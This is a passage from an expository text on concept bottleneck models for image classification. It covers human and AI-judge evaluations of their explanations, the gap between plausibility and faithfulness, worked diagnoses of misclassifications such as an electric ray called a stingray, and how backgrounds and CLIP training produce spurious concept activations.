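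- an ordinary network with a dense final layer
- the same kind of network with a sparse final layer
- a Label-free CBM with a dense final layer.

They used an automatic tool, CLIP-Dissect, to name the neurons of the ordinary networks.

Three people judged each pair, for a total of 3,150 comparisons. They saw the names of the five concepts that contributed most to each model's prediction, without bars or numbers, and said which explanation was more reasonable and why. Oikarinen and colleagues left out every concept with a negative activation or a negative weight, so an entry like "NOT a rosy breast" could not appear.

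Workers preferred the Label-free CBM's explanation in 64.2% of the ratings against the dense ordinary network and 65.2% against the sparse one. The answers were noisy. For instance, some workers called both explanations equally reasonable and then explained why one was better. After Oikarinen and colleagues dropped everyone who had contradicted themselves at least once, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%. People clearly preferred the concept layer to automatically labelled neurons, though those neurons are a fairly weak baseline.

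The researchers were surprised that sparsity made little difference when they compared the sparse and dense Label-free CBMs. They attribute this to the two models often having similar top-five lists. Those five concepts often account for 60–70% of the decision in the sparse model but only a few per cent in the dense one, which the raters had no way of seeing. Raters most often said they chose an explanation because it was "more relevant to the image" (about 80% of the time), followed by relevance to the prediction (60%). They could judge both without knowing how the model works.

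In a separate task, raters looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each concept and scored how well the concept's name fitted them. The Label-free CBM's concepts averaged 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for the ordinary network's neurons.

### CBX-Bench

Three years later there were many more kinds of CBM but still no standard way to compare their explanations. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) set out to provide one in *CBX-Bench*. They began with a human study of the Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite, a 2026 model with a revised training procedure. They used 100 images from each of CUB, Places365 and ImageNet-100, a set derived from ImageNet. Each image came from a different class, and they chose the samples so that each model's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its usual level. The study therefore includes wrong predictions, unlike the Mechanical Turk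 study.

For each prediction, Karadag and colleagues multiplied activations by class weights, kept the five largest contributions and rescaled them to sum to one. Annotators, mostly students, saw the image, its true class, and the predictions and explanations of two models. They could prefer either explanation or call the two equally good or equally bad. Three annotators judged each of three model pairs per image, for a total of 900 comparisons and 2,700 votes.

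The annotators often disagreed about which of two explanations was better. After Karadag and colleagues merged the two kinds of tie, all three annotators agreed in 283 comparisons (31.4%), only two agreed in 508 (56.4%), and the remaining 109 had no majority. Agreement was still well above chance. All three preferred the same model's explanation in 27% of comparisons, whereas people clicking the four options at random would do so about 3% of the time. The annotators therefore share some sense of what makes a good explanation.

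Collecting new votes for every new model would be slow, so Karadag and colleagues tested whether AI models could stand in for the annotators. Their "council" consists of five openly available models that can read both images and text. Each judge sees one explanation at a time and scores it from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds the five scores and rescales the total:

explanation score = (sum of the five scores − 5) / 40

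The sum of the five scores is rescaled so that five scores of 1 give 0 and five scores of 9 give 1. A sum of 33 gives 0.70. Scoring each explanation separately avoids the effect of presentation order. When the judges compared two explanations directly, swapping the order changed a judge's answer in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

When a majority of annotators preferred one model's explanation, the council agreed with them 70.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the best single judge and 50% for random rankings. Agreement was higher when the annotators were unanimous (83.3%) and lower when the comparison included ties (56.9%, against 34.9% for chance). Karadag and colleagues tried several scales and voting rules and chose the council that best matched these same votes, so its agreement with new annotators may be a little lower.

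They then used the council to score all three models and two others: CaBM, which derives its concepts from written captions of the image, and V2C-CBM, a 2025 model. In the table below, the explanation scores come from the 100 sampled images and the accuracies from the full test sets.

| Model | CUB score | CUB accuracy | ImageNet-100 score | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Places365 score | Places365 accuracy |
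|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% | 0.74 | 75.1% | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% | 0.55 | 73.2% | 0.58 | 41.9% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% | 0.55 | 81.6% | 0.60 | 54.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 0.49 | 74.3% | 0.50 | 72.0% | 0.60 | 43.7% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% | 0.37 | 84.1% | – | – |

On ImageNet-100, V2C-CBM has the highest accuracy and the lowest explanation score. CaBM has the best explanation scores on both datasets where it was available, but ranks third in accuracy. A model can evidently classify well while listing concepts that the judges find unconvincing, so accuracy is a poor guide to explanation quality.

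The finer rankings deserve less confidence. On Places365, first and last place are less than one point apart in the judges' combined total of 45. The human study did not include CaBM or V2C-CBM, so nobody has checked whether people would also rank them first and last. Three of the five CBX-Bench authors also worked on CaBM.

### Why a preferred explanation may not be true of the model

Research on explanations distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. Votes and ratings measure plausibility. CBX-Bench's instructions to its judges list "Concept Faithfulness" as a criterion, but define it with the question "Do weights reflect plausible discriminative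 importance?" A judge who sees only a picture and five concepts with their scores can hardly assess more than plausibility.

Suppose two bird models both label image A "Waterbird". One relies mostly on webbed feet and the other mostly on open water, and both charts show this accurately. Most people would probably prefer the chart with the feet, because feet are a better reason for the label. They would be judging the models' reasons, not the accuracy of the charts. If someone deleted "open water" from the second chart, people might like it better, although it would now hide the main cause of the prediction and the most useful entry for anyone checking whether the model relies on the scene.

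In the Mechanical Turk study, raters had no clear preference between lists that covered most of a decision and lists that covered a few per cent of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on a different kind of model, similarly concludes that plausibility and measured faithfulness need not improve together.

Karadag and colleagues accept this limit and say that their rankings do not prove that the top explanation is fully faithful. Even exact contributions can mislead, because a concept's name may not describe what its activation measures, or the chart may leave out contributions that make up most of the sum.

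*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two tests for omissions that don't rely on people's opinions. The sufficiency test keeps only the concepts with the largest contributions and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The comprehensiveness test removes those concepts and measures how much performance drops, compared with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that also supported the prediction.

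In image A, keeping only webbed feet and open water leaves a margin of 4.08 and a 98% probability of "Waterbird". Removing both leaves a margin of 0.70, which comes from perching claws, and lowers the probability to 67%. The two concepts are therefore sufficient for the prediction and affect its probability, but the model would still predict "Waterbird" without them. Neither test can show that the activation called "open water" tracks water.

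### What people can do with an explanation

Asking people to predict the model's output is a more demanding test than asking for a preference. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran this test with 125 participants from Mechanical Turk in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Each participant saw ten scene photographs with one of four kinds of explanation. Three kinds used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth showed ten example images for each class.

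In the concept groups, participants ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph. The interface updated the scores of four possible classes from these ticks, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the model's class the highest score, so another class could score highest only if participants made mistakes in recognising concepts.

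| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, the predictions in the table are the classes that scored highest based on the concepts participants ticked. With more concepts to check, participants took longer and missed more of them, and the predictions didn't improve. Even eight concepts were barely better than example images, and the results varied widely between participants. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked how long an explanation should be, given that longer ones matched the model more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64.

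The study tested the general form of these explanations, a weighted sum of concepts, using a simple model fitted to imitate a scene classifier. A CBM supplies the activations, so its users don't have to find every concept. But to check the activations they need to recognise the concepts, and the study suggests that they would miss more than a quarter of those present even with a list of eight. A Label-free CBM has 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, which is near the upper limit of what most people wanted.

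Explanations can also influence what people decide. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 104 people play blackjack with a CBM suggesting moves. Showing the concepts, such as the value of the player's hand, raised players' agreement with the model from 79.8% to 84.5% when the model was accurate and from 70.4% to 73.9% when it was less accurate. Players' own accuracy also rose, from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one, so at least some of the added agreement was justified.

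Their ratings were less informative. On a questionnaire about explanation quality, users of the accurate model gave an average score of 0.78 with concepts and 0.74 with no explanation. Each group had only 13 people, so small differences mean little, but a rating that is nearly the same without an explanation is not a good measure of the explanation.

Furby and colleagues also asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. On images where participants did not adjust any concepts, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, which the researchers read as a sign of too much trust. Where participants adjusted a concept, they agreed with the model's original answer 65.6% of the time, closer to its 70% accuracy. Adjusting concepts may have made participants more careful, or they may have done so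 mainly on images where they already had doubts.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran larger studies, with 705 participants in total. In one, people told two species of sparrow apart, either alone or with help from a CBM that had six concepts and was right on eight of every ten images. People working alone classified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 79% for those who saw only the model's label, 82% for those who also saw its concepts, and 83% for those who could change the concepts too. Only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone, and neither differed significantly from the label-only group.

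About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. The rest reached 86%, significantly more than the label-only group, though they may have been more motivated. They were slightly less inclined than the label-only group to say that the model could outperform a novice. The conditions were favourable because Bogani and colleagues had checked by hand that all the concepts were clearly visible in every photograph.

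In their other study, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Seeing the concepts gave no overall advantage over seeing the label alone. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw both its label and its concepts classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label.

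## How do the scores explain a wrong prediction?

Seeing the concepts helped people catch the model's errors in the email study, but Bogani and colleagues found no significant improvement in error detection with sparrows. A reader can't tell from a list of concepts which one caused an error, and sometimes the cause isn't on the list. To find the cause, the reader also needs to see the scores for the correct class and look carefully at the photograph.

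### A procedure for a single error

1. Look at the photograph and decide whether its label is right, preferably before seeing any scores.
2. List the contributions to the predicted class and to the true class, with a total for the concepts that don't fit on the chart.
3. Subtract one list from the other. Concepts with a positive margin contribution pushed the model towards the wrong class, and those with a negative one supported the right class.
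4. For each concept with a large margin contribution, check whether it is in the photograph.
5. If it is, check whether its weights for the two classes are reasonable.
6. Correct the suspected value and recompute the prediction.

Oikarinen and colleagues follow a similar order, checking the label first, then the most active concepts, and attributing the error to the weights only if both look right. Margins are a better starting point than activations, because a highly active concept may contribute equally to both classes.

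The last step needs only a little arithmetic. Correcting concept j from aⱼ to aⱼ* changes the margin between the two classes by

change in margin = (W_predicted,ⱼ − W_true,ⱼ) × (aⱼ* − aⱼ)

If the wrong class leads the correct one by 0.5 and correcting a concept reduces that lead by 0.3, the concept contributed to the error, but correcting it alone would not have prevented the error. Recomputing every logit is safer, since a third class may win once the predicted class's logit drops.

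A reader who checks only the largest contributions can miss a concept that the model failed to detect. To illustrate interventions, Bogani and colleagues use a bird that their model assigns to the wrong species because it fails to detect the striped chest. The model treats each concept as either present or absent, so if absence counts as 0, the undetected stripes contribute nothing and won't be among the largest contributions. To catch such an error, a reader also has to pick out visible features that distinguish the correct class from the predicted one and look up their activations.

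### Four kinds of error

When Oikarinen and colleagues examined their ImageNet model, they found four kinds of error: a bad label, a missing concept, a wrong activation and a wrong weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) divides errors more coarsely, into mislabelled data and faults in either stage of the model.

A prediction can count as an error because the image's label is bad or ambiguous, even though the model may be right. Rao and colleagues give a likely example from Places365, a photograph labeled "orchard" that DN-CBM classified as a cultivated field. They think the photograph looks more like a cultivated field, and they can see all the top concepts in it. The two classes also overlap, since an orchard is cultivated land. But Rao and colleagues built the model and have an interest in blaming the label, so it would be better to ask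 people who haven't seen the model's answer.

The Label-free CBM classified a barn spider as a European garden spider, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to the lack of a suitable concept. They make the same point about snakes, where telling two species apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to describe. In such a case, every leading concept may be correct for the photograph without distinguishing the two species.

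This is a problem for their procedure, which takes correct-looking activations as a sign that neither a wrong activation nor a missing concept caused the error. Activations should also look correct when a concept is missing. A better test is to search the full concept list for one that is visible in the photograph and distinguishes the two classes. If the list has no such concept, changing the weights can only make the model favour one species for irrelevant reasons. Adding a concept requires retraining the concept layer and the final layer.

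A prediction can be wrong because a concept's activation is wrong. The Label-free CBM classified a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat. The concept "a hat" had an activation of 2.70, or 2.7 standard deviations above its training average. When Oikarinen and colleagues set it to 0 and left everything else unchanged, the prediction became "strainer", so the error depended on this false activation. The bowl of a strainer looks a little like the crown of a hat, which might explain the activation, but the contribution scores can't be used to check this because they only cover what happens after the concept layer.

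*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar error, in which a model predicted "barbershop" because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" activated strongly, although the image contained no such sign. The concept's name contains the class name, so the explanation does little more than repeat the prediction. The researchers corrected the error by setting the concept to 0 in the model's representation of the class "barbershop". This is closer to removing a class weight than to correcting what the model detected. If kept, the change would also affect photographs of real barbershops with signs.

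People often miss wrong activations when they check them. In the sparrow study, participants who could edit concepts changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. Even those who made at least one change corrected only about half of the wrong values. With emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, participants changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones.

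A wrong prediction can come from wrong weights. The Label-free CBM classified a hamper as a shopping basket, and its five most active concepts included "a fishing net", "made of rope or string" and two kinds of basket. Oikarinen and colleagues looked into the difference and concluded that hampers are more often woven, so "made of rope or string" should have counted more towards "hamper". They also concluded that "a green color" should have had more weight in distinguishing a grasshopper from a cricket.

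These diagnoses depend on knowledge from outside the model, and one photograph cannot establish them. A class weight applies to every image, so a weight that is wrong for this hamper may be right for most other images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend checking any change on a validation set.

The hamper example also shows that the four kinds of error overlap. A photograph of a hamper is unlikely to contain a fishing net, so at least one activation was probably wrong too. Asking which correction would have changed the prediction is often more useful than classifying the error.

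### An electric ray classified as a stingray

Schrodi and colleagues publish enough numbers to work through most of the procedure for their electric ray. For each of the two classes, they list the logit and the five largest contributions by absolute value, with their weights and similarities. The logit for the wrong class, "stingray", was slightly higher than the logit for "electric ray", at 1.97 compared with 1.65. If these were the only two classes, "stingray" would have a probability of 58%.

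| Concept | Similarity to the image | Weight for "stingray" | Weight for "electric ray" | Contribution to "stingray" | Contribution to "electric ray" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue/green dots | 5.87 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.77 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 2.45 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Dotted ray skin | 1.30 | −0.72 | 0.48 | −0.93 | 0.62 | −1.56 |
| Green | 1.75 | −0.21 | not listed | −0.36 | not listed | |
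| Unnamed concept | 1.19 | −0.17 | not listed | −0.20 | not listed | |
| Sand ground | 0.66 | not listed | 0.35 | not listed | 0.23 | |
| Meadow | 0.64 | not listed | −0.28 | not listed | −0.18 | |
| Total of the listed contributions | | | | 1.94 | 2.15 | −0.21 |
| Everything else | | | | 0.03 | −0.50 | 0.53 |
| Logit | | | | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.32 |

Both of the concepts that pushed the model towards "stingray" involve blue. "Blue/green dots" contributed mainly through its very high similarity, and "blue dotted ray skin" through a larger difference between its weights. The weights seem defensible, since some stingrays have bright blue spots, so the error probably lies in the activations. The photographer may have taken the picture underwater, where everything looks bluer, which may have led the model to mistake ordinary spots for blue ones. This explanation fits the numbers well, but they don't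 test it.

Other explanations fit just as well. Any one of these changes would bring the two classes level, provided that the values stay above the offset at which the model's gate switches a concept off:

- lowering "blue/green dots" from 5.87 to about 4.28
- lowering "blue dotted ray skin" from 2.45 to about 1.44
- raising "dotted ray skin" from 1.30 to about 1.56.

The smallest change is to the concept that already favoured the right answer. So a person could attribute the error to the model detecting too much blue, or to it responding too weakly to the dots.

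*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* automates this kind of search. It edits one concept at a time, choosing the edit with the largest gain, and recomputes the prediction after each edit until the model predicts the target class. These edits form a counterfactual explanation, a description of what would have had to change for the model to predict that class. The explanation helps show how close the decision was, but it can't identify the faulty activation in the electric ray photograph, because three different edits would each be enough.

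The published lists also leave out the part of the scores that decided the outcome. The listed contributions add up to 1.94 for "stingray" and 2.15 for "electric ray", so with these alone the model would have correctly predicted "electric ray". Everything else adds 0.03 to "stingray" and subtracts 0.50 from "electric ray", which turns a 0.21 lead for the correct class into a 0.32 lead for the wrong one.

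"Everything else" includes the bias terms, the concepts outside the top five, and the mismatch between the published scores and the gated activations that the model uses. Because the lists rank contributions by absolute value, no unlisted concept can add or subtract more than 0.18 for "electric ray", so it would take at least three to account for the missing 0.50 on their own. The margins of the three concepts in both lists add up to 0.40 in favour of "stingray", which is close enough to the real figure of 0.32 that someone who looked only at those concepts would never notice the gap.

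Schrodi and colleagues gave the photograph and these numbers to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. They told it the correct class and asked which weights to change, and by how much, so that the concept bottleneck model would classify this image correctly without changing any other classifications. They did not ask GPT-4o to explain the error.

The published reply proposes raising the "electric ray" weights for the two dotted-skin concepts and lowering the "stingray" weights for the two blue ones. These changes would move the margin by about 1.6, five times as much as necessary. Schrodi and colleagues found that such proposals were often too strong and caused new errors, so they scaled the changes down. A correction like this is weak evidence about the cause of the error, because a large enough change to the weights of any active concept can reverse the order of two logits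 only 0.32 apart.

### Building a story from five words

Most published explanations include far fewer numbers. For an ImageNet photograph of a water jug that DN-CBM classified as a lemon, Rao and colleagues discuss five concepts: "yellow", "fruits", "balloons", "alcoholic" and "shakes". They point out that the picture also contains a prominent lemon, which in their reading activates "yellow" through its colour, "fruits" through its category and "balloons" through its shape. They suggest that "alcoholic" and "shakes" relate to drinks served in such jugs, and that the other three concepts outweighed these two.

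The lemon explanation is convincing because anyone can check that the lemon is in the photograph. Its presence also means that "yellow" and "fruits" were correct activations with sensible weights. The error is partly a labelling problem, since the photograph contains two objects and its label names only one. A list of concepts also cannot mark which object is the main subject.

The interpretation of the two drink concepts is less certain. Their contributions to the decision, "lemon", are among the largest. If those contributions were positive, the concepts helped "lemon" win and were not outweighed. This is also plausible, since people put lemon in many drinks. Only the concepts' contributions to "water jug" could show which class they favoured, and the explanation doesn't include those.

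DN-CBM classified a photograph of a raceway as an auto showroom. The top five concepts are three car models ("chevelle", "corvette" and "mustang"), "garage" and "lowered". Rao and colleagues note that both classes probably share car-related concepts. They suggest that a car with an open hood activated "garage" and "lowered" and caused the error.

If the three car models contribute about equally to both classes, they cancel out, and "garage" and "lowered" may well have decided the prediction. Without the scores for "raceway", there is no way to know whether they cancel out. "Lowered" is also ambiguous. Car enthusiasts use it for a car with shortened suspension, which would suit a raceway at least as well as a showroom. DN-CBM's concept names are only approximate, so the concept may not correspond exactly to either meaning.

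Stories like these are easy to build because the reader already knows the outcome. Rao and colleagues count look-alikes and associations as relevant, and nearly any word can pass as one or the other. They label some concepts as mistakes, such as "truth" for the memorial plaque, but a reader could probably find an association for that one too, since a memorial's inscription is supposed to be true. Their explanations are more convincing for two other errors, a lagoon classified as a lake and a bus station classified as an airport terminal, because they point to concepts for things that are not in the picture.

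The explanation for an error also depends on which concepts are available to the model. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a new concept list and retrained their ImageNet model. Its accuracy was almost the same (71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95%), but the explanations for the same photographs changed noticeably. For one image, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important in both models but had different contributions, and other concepts differed. Each explanation describes its own model, so neither is wrong. But an explanation that appears with only one of the lists is probably a poor guide to what makes the photograph difficult.

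### Checks that a story can fail

An explanation of an error is more credible if it has passed a test that could have refuted it. Oikarinen and colleagues applied the simplest such test to the strainer by setting the false activation of "a hat" to 0. The prediction changed, whereas it would have stayed the same if the activation had not mattered.

A successful correction still needs a comparison, because other changes might have worked equally well. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* includes such a control in a larger experiment. The researchers raise the activation of every concept that the labels mark as present in an image, then repeat the procedure with the labels randomly shuffled among the concepts. The shuffled version raises the same number of activations per image, so any extra improvement from the real labels must come from what the concepts mean. For a single error, a person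 could change several other concepts by the same amount and count how many changes also correct the prediction.

*FaCT* (2025) uses concept contributions to study a basketball photograph that a model classified as volleyball. It also tests the contribution scores by deleting concepts in order of importance. Accuracy fell sharply after only a few deletions, and more steeply than with approximate measures of importance. This supports the scores but not necessarily the explanation suggested by the concepts' names, since an important concept can still have a misleading name.

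Changing the photograph tests more of the explanation, because the change passes through the whole network. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, examined a photograph of an indigo bunting, a mostly blue bird, that an ordinary network had classified as a goldfinch. Their method trains an additional branch to recognise concepts and measures how much each one affects the probability of a class. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When they covered the photograph's yellow regions patch by patch, the scores reversed and the network classified the bird correctly.

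The yellow regions therefore affected the prediction, which the concept scores alone could not have shown. Covering a patch also removes its shape and texture, so the colour may not be the whole explanation. Covering patches of the same size elsewhere in the picture would show whether the yellow ones affected the prediction more than others.

Looking at many errors together helps to show whether a mistake is isolated or part of a pattern. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) takes classes that a model confuses and measures, across the images, both the concepts that lower the score of the true class and those that raise the score of a wrong one. The same approach would show whether "a hat" was falsely active in only one photograph of a strainer or in most of the strainers that the model misclassified. If it was active in most of them, the concept itself would need attention, and correcting single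 images would achieve little.

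## How does the scene around an object lead to a wrong prediction, and how do the scores reveal it?

A photograph's background can cause an error in two ways. The model may detect the scene correctly but give it so much weight that it overrides the object, so that a landbird on a lake is classified as a "Waterbird". In this case every activation can be right, and the fault lies in the class weights. The scene may also falsely activate a concept for something often found there, such as a canoe on an empty lake. That activation then counts as evidence for the wrong class, even though the class weights may be sensible.

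### A landbird on a lake

Image B shows a landbird in front of a large lake. The invented bird model, with the same weights as before, gives these scores:

| Concept | Activation in image B | Contribution to Waterbird | Contribution to Landbird | Margin contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | −0.4 | −0.36 | 0.28 | −0.64 |
| Perching claws | 0.8 | −0.48 | 0.64 | −1.12 |
| Open water | 2.0 | 1.60 | −1.20 | 2.80 |
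| Logit | | 0.76 | −0.28 | 1.04 |

The model predicts "Waterbird" with a probability of about 74%. All three activations fit the photograph. The two bird concepts contribute a combined 1.76 towards "Landbird", but open water contributes 2.80 towards "Waterbird".

Each unit of open water adds 1.4 to the margin, so the prediction changes at an activation of about 1.26. The lake in image A had an activation of 1.2, so the model would have narrowly classified the same landbird correctly in front of that lake. In front of an average background, it would predict "Landbird" with a probability of 85%. The lake really is there, so setting open water to 0 would not correct a mistaken activation the way setting "hat" to 0 did for the strainer.

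The opposite error, where the model classifies a waterbird in a field as a landbird, can be harder to spot. With standardised activations, the chart lists "NOT open water" as evidence for "Landbird". DN-CBM has no "NOT" concepts, so if the model misclassifies a waterbird because its usual water is missing, the chart has no entry for the water. A reader would notice the missing water only by comparing the chart with one for a typical waterbird.

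Training produces large background weights when the background helps predict the class. In the Waterbirds training images, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water. If the bird's visible features don't depend on the background, seeing water multiplies the odds of "Waterbird" by 0.95/0.05 = 19. On the scale of the margin contributions, this is ln 19, or about 2.94, close to what open water contributes in image B. In the test images, half of each kind of bird is on water, so water should leave the odds unchanged and contribute ln 1 = 0. A lake may also be easier to detect than a bird's feet, which can be tiny or under water, and this would also favor a large weight on water.

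Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, found this kind of reliance in a Post-hoc CBM they trained on Waterbirds, with CLIP supplying the concept scores. Its top concepts for "Waterbird" included "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake", and those for "Landbird" included "forest" and "tree". Average accuracy was 63.5%, but only 25.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. Guessing would get 50% of these images right, so something in the photographs consistently led the model to the wrong class.

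### How scenes get into the concept list

The final layer can give a scene its own weight only if the concept list includes that scene. The 112 attributes in the bird model of Koh and colleagues all describe birds. DN-CBM uses the concepts its autoencoder finds in CLIP's embeddings, and these include places and activities as well as objects.

Many of the Label-free CBM's context concepts come from the GPT-3 prompt for things commonly seen around each class. Oikarinen and colleagues then filter the list, but none of the filters checks whether a concept describes the object itself. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and cars, the filters deleted "the ocean" only because the list already contained "the sea", and "a street" because it contained "a road". Both "the sea" and "a road" stayed in the model.

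A model can still rely on the scene when its concept list contains no scene concepts. Enouen and Galhotra point out that CBMs with a fixed, labelled list of concepts can also learn shortcuts, but the shortcuts are then hidden among the other concepts. A reader who sees "open water" at the top of a chart can at least suspect that the scene influenced the prediction. In a model whose list contains only bird parts, the same lake might raise the activation of "webbed feet", and the reader would have much less reason to suspect a problem.

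"Tree-clinging-like body", another of the top landbird concepts in the Waterbirds model, may be an example. The name describes a bird's shape, but CLIP could easily be responding to the tree.

### A canoe on an empty lake

In two of its errors on Places365, DN-CBM detected concepts that weren't in the picture. It classified a lagoon as a natural lake, and the concept it detected most strongly was "canoeing". It also classified an indoor bus station as an airport terminal, with "plane" among the top concepts. Rao and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations between concepts caused both activations.

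The weights could be reasonable in both cases. A photograph with a plane in it is much more likely to show an airport terminal than a bus station, so "plane" should favour the terminal. Suppose, for example, that one unit of "plane" adds 1.5 to the margin of "airport terminal" over "bus station", one unit of "seats" adds 0.2 and one unit of "buses" subtracts 1.6. If the activations are 1.0 for "plane", 1.5 for "seats" and 0.6 for "buses", the margin is 1.50 + 0.30 − 0.96 = 0.84 and the model predicts "airport terminal". If "plane" had its correct value of 0, the margin would be −0.66 and the model would predict "bus station".

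A false activation like this can also cause the same evidence to be counted twice. If the rows of seats helped activate "plane", they contribute to the prediction once through their own concept and again through "plane". A reader of the chart sees two separate pieces of evidence, although both come from the same seats in the photograph.

It is less clear that the absent concepts decided these two predictions, because Rao and colleagues list the top concepts for the predicted class only. People canoe on lagoons as well as lakes, so "canoeing" may support both classes about equally and have a margin contribution near zero. "Plane" is more likely to have caused an error, because few bus stations have planes. But Rao and colleagues say that the bus station looks very much like an airport terminal and that the lagoon looks more like a lake, so the model might have made both errors without any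 false activation. Recomputing the predictions with the absent concepts set to 0 would show whether the errors remain.

### When the surroundings are fair evidence

In scene classification, the surroundings are what the model has to classify, so it is reasonable for a model to use the water and the shore to recognise a lake. If there had been a canoe in the lagoon photograph, "canoeing" would have been a fair but weak clue. The classes also overlap. A lagoon is a shallow stretch of water behind a sandbank or reef, and if a photograph taken from the shore leaves out the barrier, as it may, the picture could just as well show a lake.

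Some correct scene concepts are still of little use. Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, studied an ordinary network that sorted photographs into 16 kinds of scene. They gave each concept a uniqueness score:

uniqueness = 1 − (number of scene classes in which the concept appears) / (number of scene classes)

"Wall" appeared in 15 of the 16 classes and scored 0.06, and "floor" appeared in 12 and scored 0.25. The network had trouble with airport terminals even though it recognised the concepts in them well. Floors and ceilings appeared in at least 45 of the 50 terminals in the sample, but they also appear in most other indoor scenes. Armchairs and shops, which are more distinctive of a terminal, appeared in only one image each. Xie and colleagues conclude that concepts common to many scenes may mislead the network, though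 they base this on fairly weak correlations across 16 classes.

This suggests why a plane that isn't in the image could matter so much. In a linear CBM, concepts that a bus station and an airport terminal share largely cancel in the margin if their weights for the two classes are similar. The margin then depends mostly on the few concepts that separate the classes, so a false activation of one of them can easily decide the prediction.

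When the class is an object, a model can reasonably use the background, as birdwatchers use habitat, if the link between the two will hold in the photographs on which people will use the model. If a model sorts photographs of wild birds, and 95% of the waterbirds in them are on water, then calling image B a "Waterbird" is a reasonable prediction that happened to be wrong. The same weights would be a serious fault in a model for zoo photographs, or for finding species in unusual places. Enouen and Galhotra's method similarly lets an expert keep a "spurious" concept that they know will work well in practice. The contribution scores are the same in all these cases, so the expert has to know where the photographs will come from.

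### Why image-text training could link canoes to lakes

Rao and colleagues think it likely that photographs of canoeing usually show lakes and that CLIP or DN-CBM learned this link. For the bus station, they say CLIP "might" have learned the correlation. They did not test either explanation and left the question to future research.

CLIP's training objective makes the idea plausible. For one image in a batch, the loss is

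loss = −log [ exp(I · T⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(I · T / τ) ]

Here I is the image's vector, T⁺ is the vector of its own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates their scores. The loss is low when the image's own caption scores well above the others.

Suppose the image shows a canoe on a lake, its caption is "canoeing at sunset", and the other captions in the batch describe kitchens, dogs and weddings. Recognising the lake is enough to pick out the right caption. Training moves the image's vector and the caption's vector closer together whether or not the image network has detected the canoe. After many such pairs, the text vector for "canoeing" may be close to the vectors of lake photographs in general. Detecting the canoe would lower the loss only in batches that also contain a caption like "an empty lake at sunset", and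 these are rare. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, that the wrong captions are usually so different from the right one that CLIP can do well without learning the details of a picture.

One benchmark tests how well CLIP notices that an object is missing. Each image comes with one correct caption and 27 wrong ones. In 21 of the wrong captions, GPT-4 inserted one to three objects that are not in the picture. Some of these objects were chosen at random, some were common in the whole dataset, and some often appear together with the objects in the picture. The other six captions left out or altered something in the picture. One widely used version of CLIP gave the correct caption the highest score for only 19.0% of images, and a smaller version did so for 14.3%. Picking at random would give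 3.6%.

The test is strict, because an image counts as a failure if even one wrong caption scores higher than the correct one. The score also combines all the kinds of wrong caption, so it doesn't isolate the effect of objects that usually occur together. It does show that CLIP often gives a higher score to a description that doesn't match the picture. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller version further on captions with this kind of error, its score rose from 14.3% to 82.5%. Some of that gain may come from learning to recognise GPT-4's edits, but such a large improvement suggests that the original training never required CLIP to detect whether an object was present. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests for the same weakness in single concepts by comparing CLIP's scores for images with and without them.

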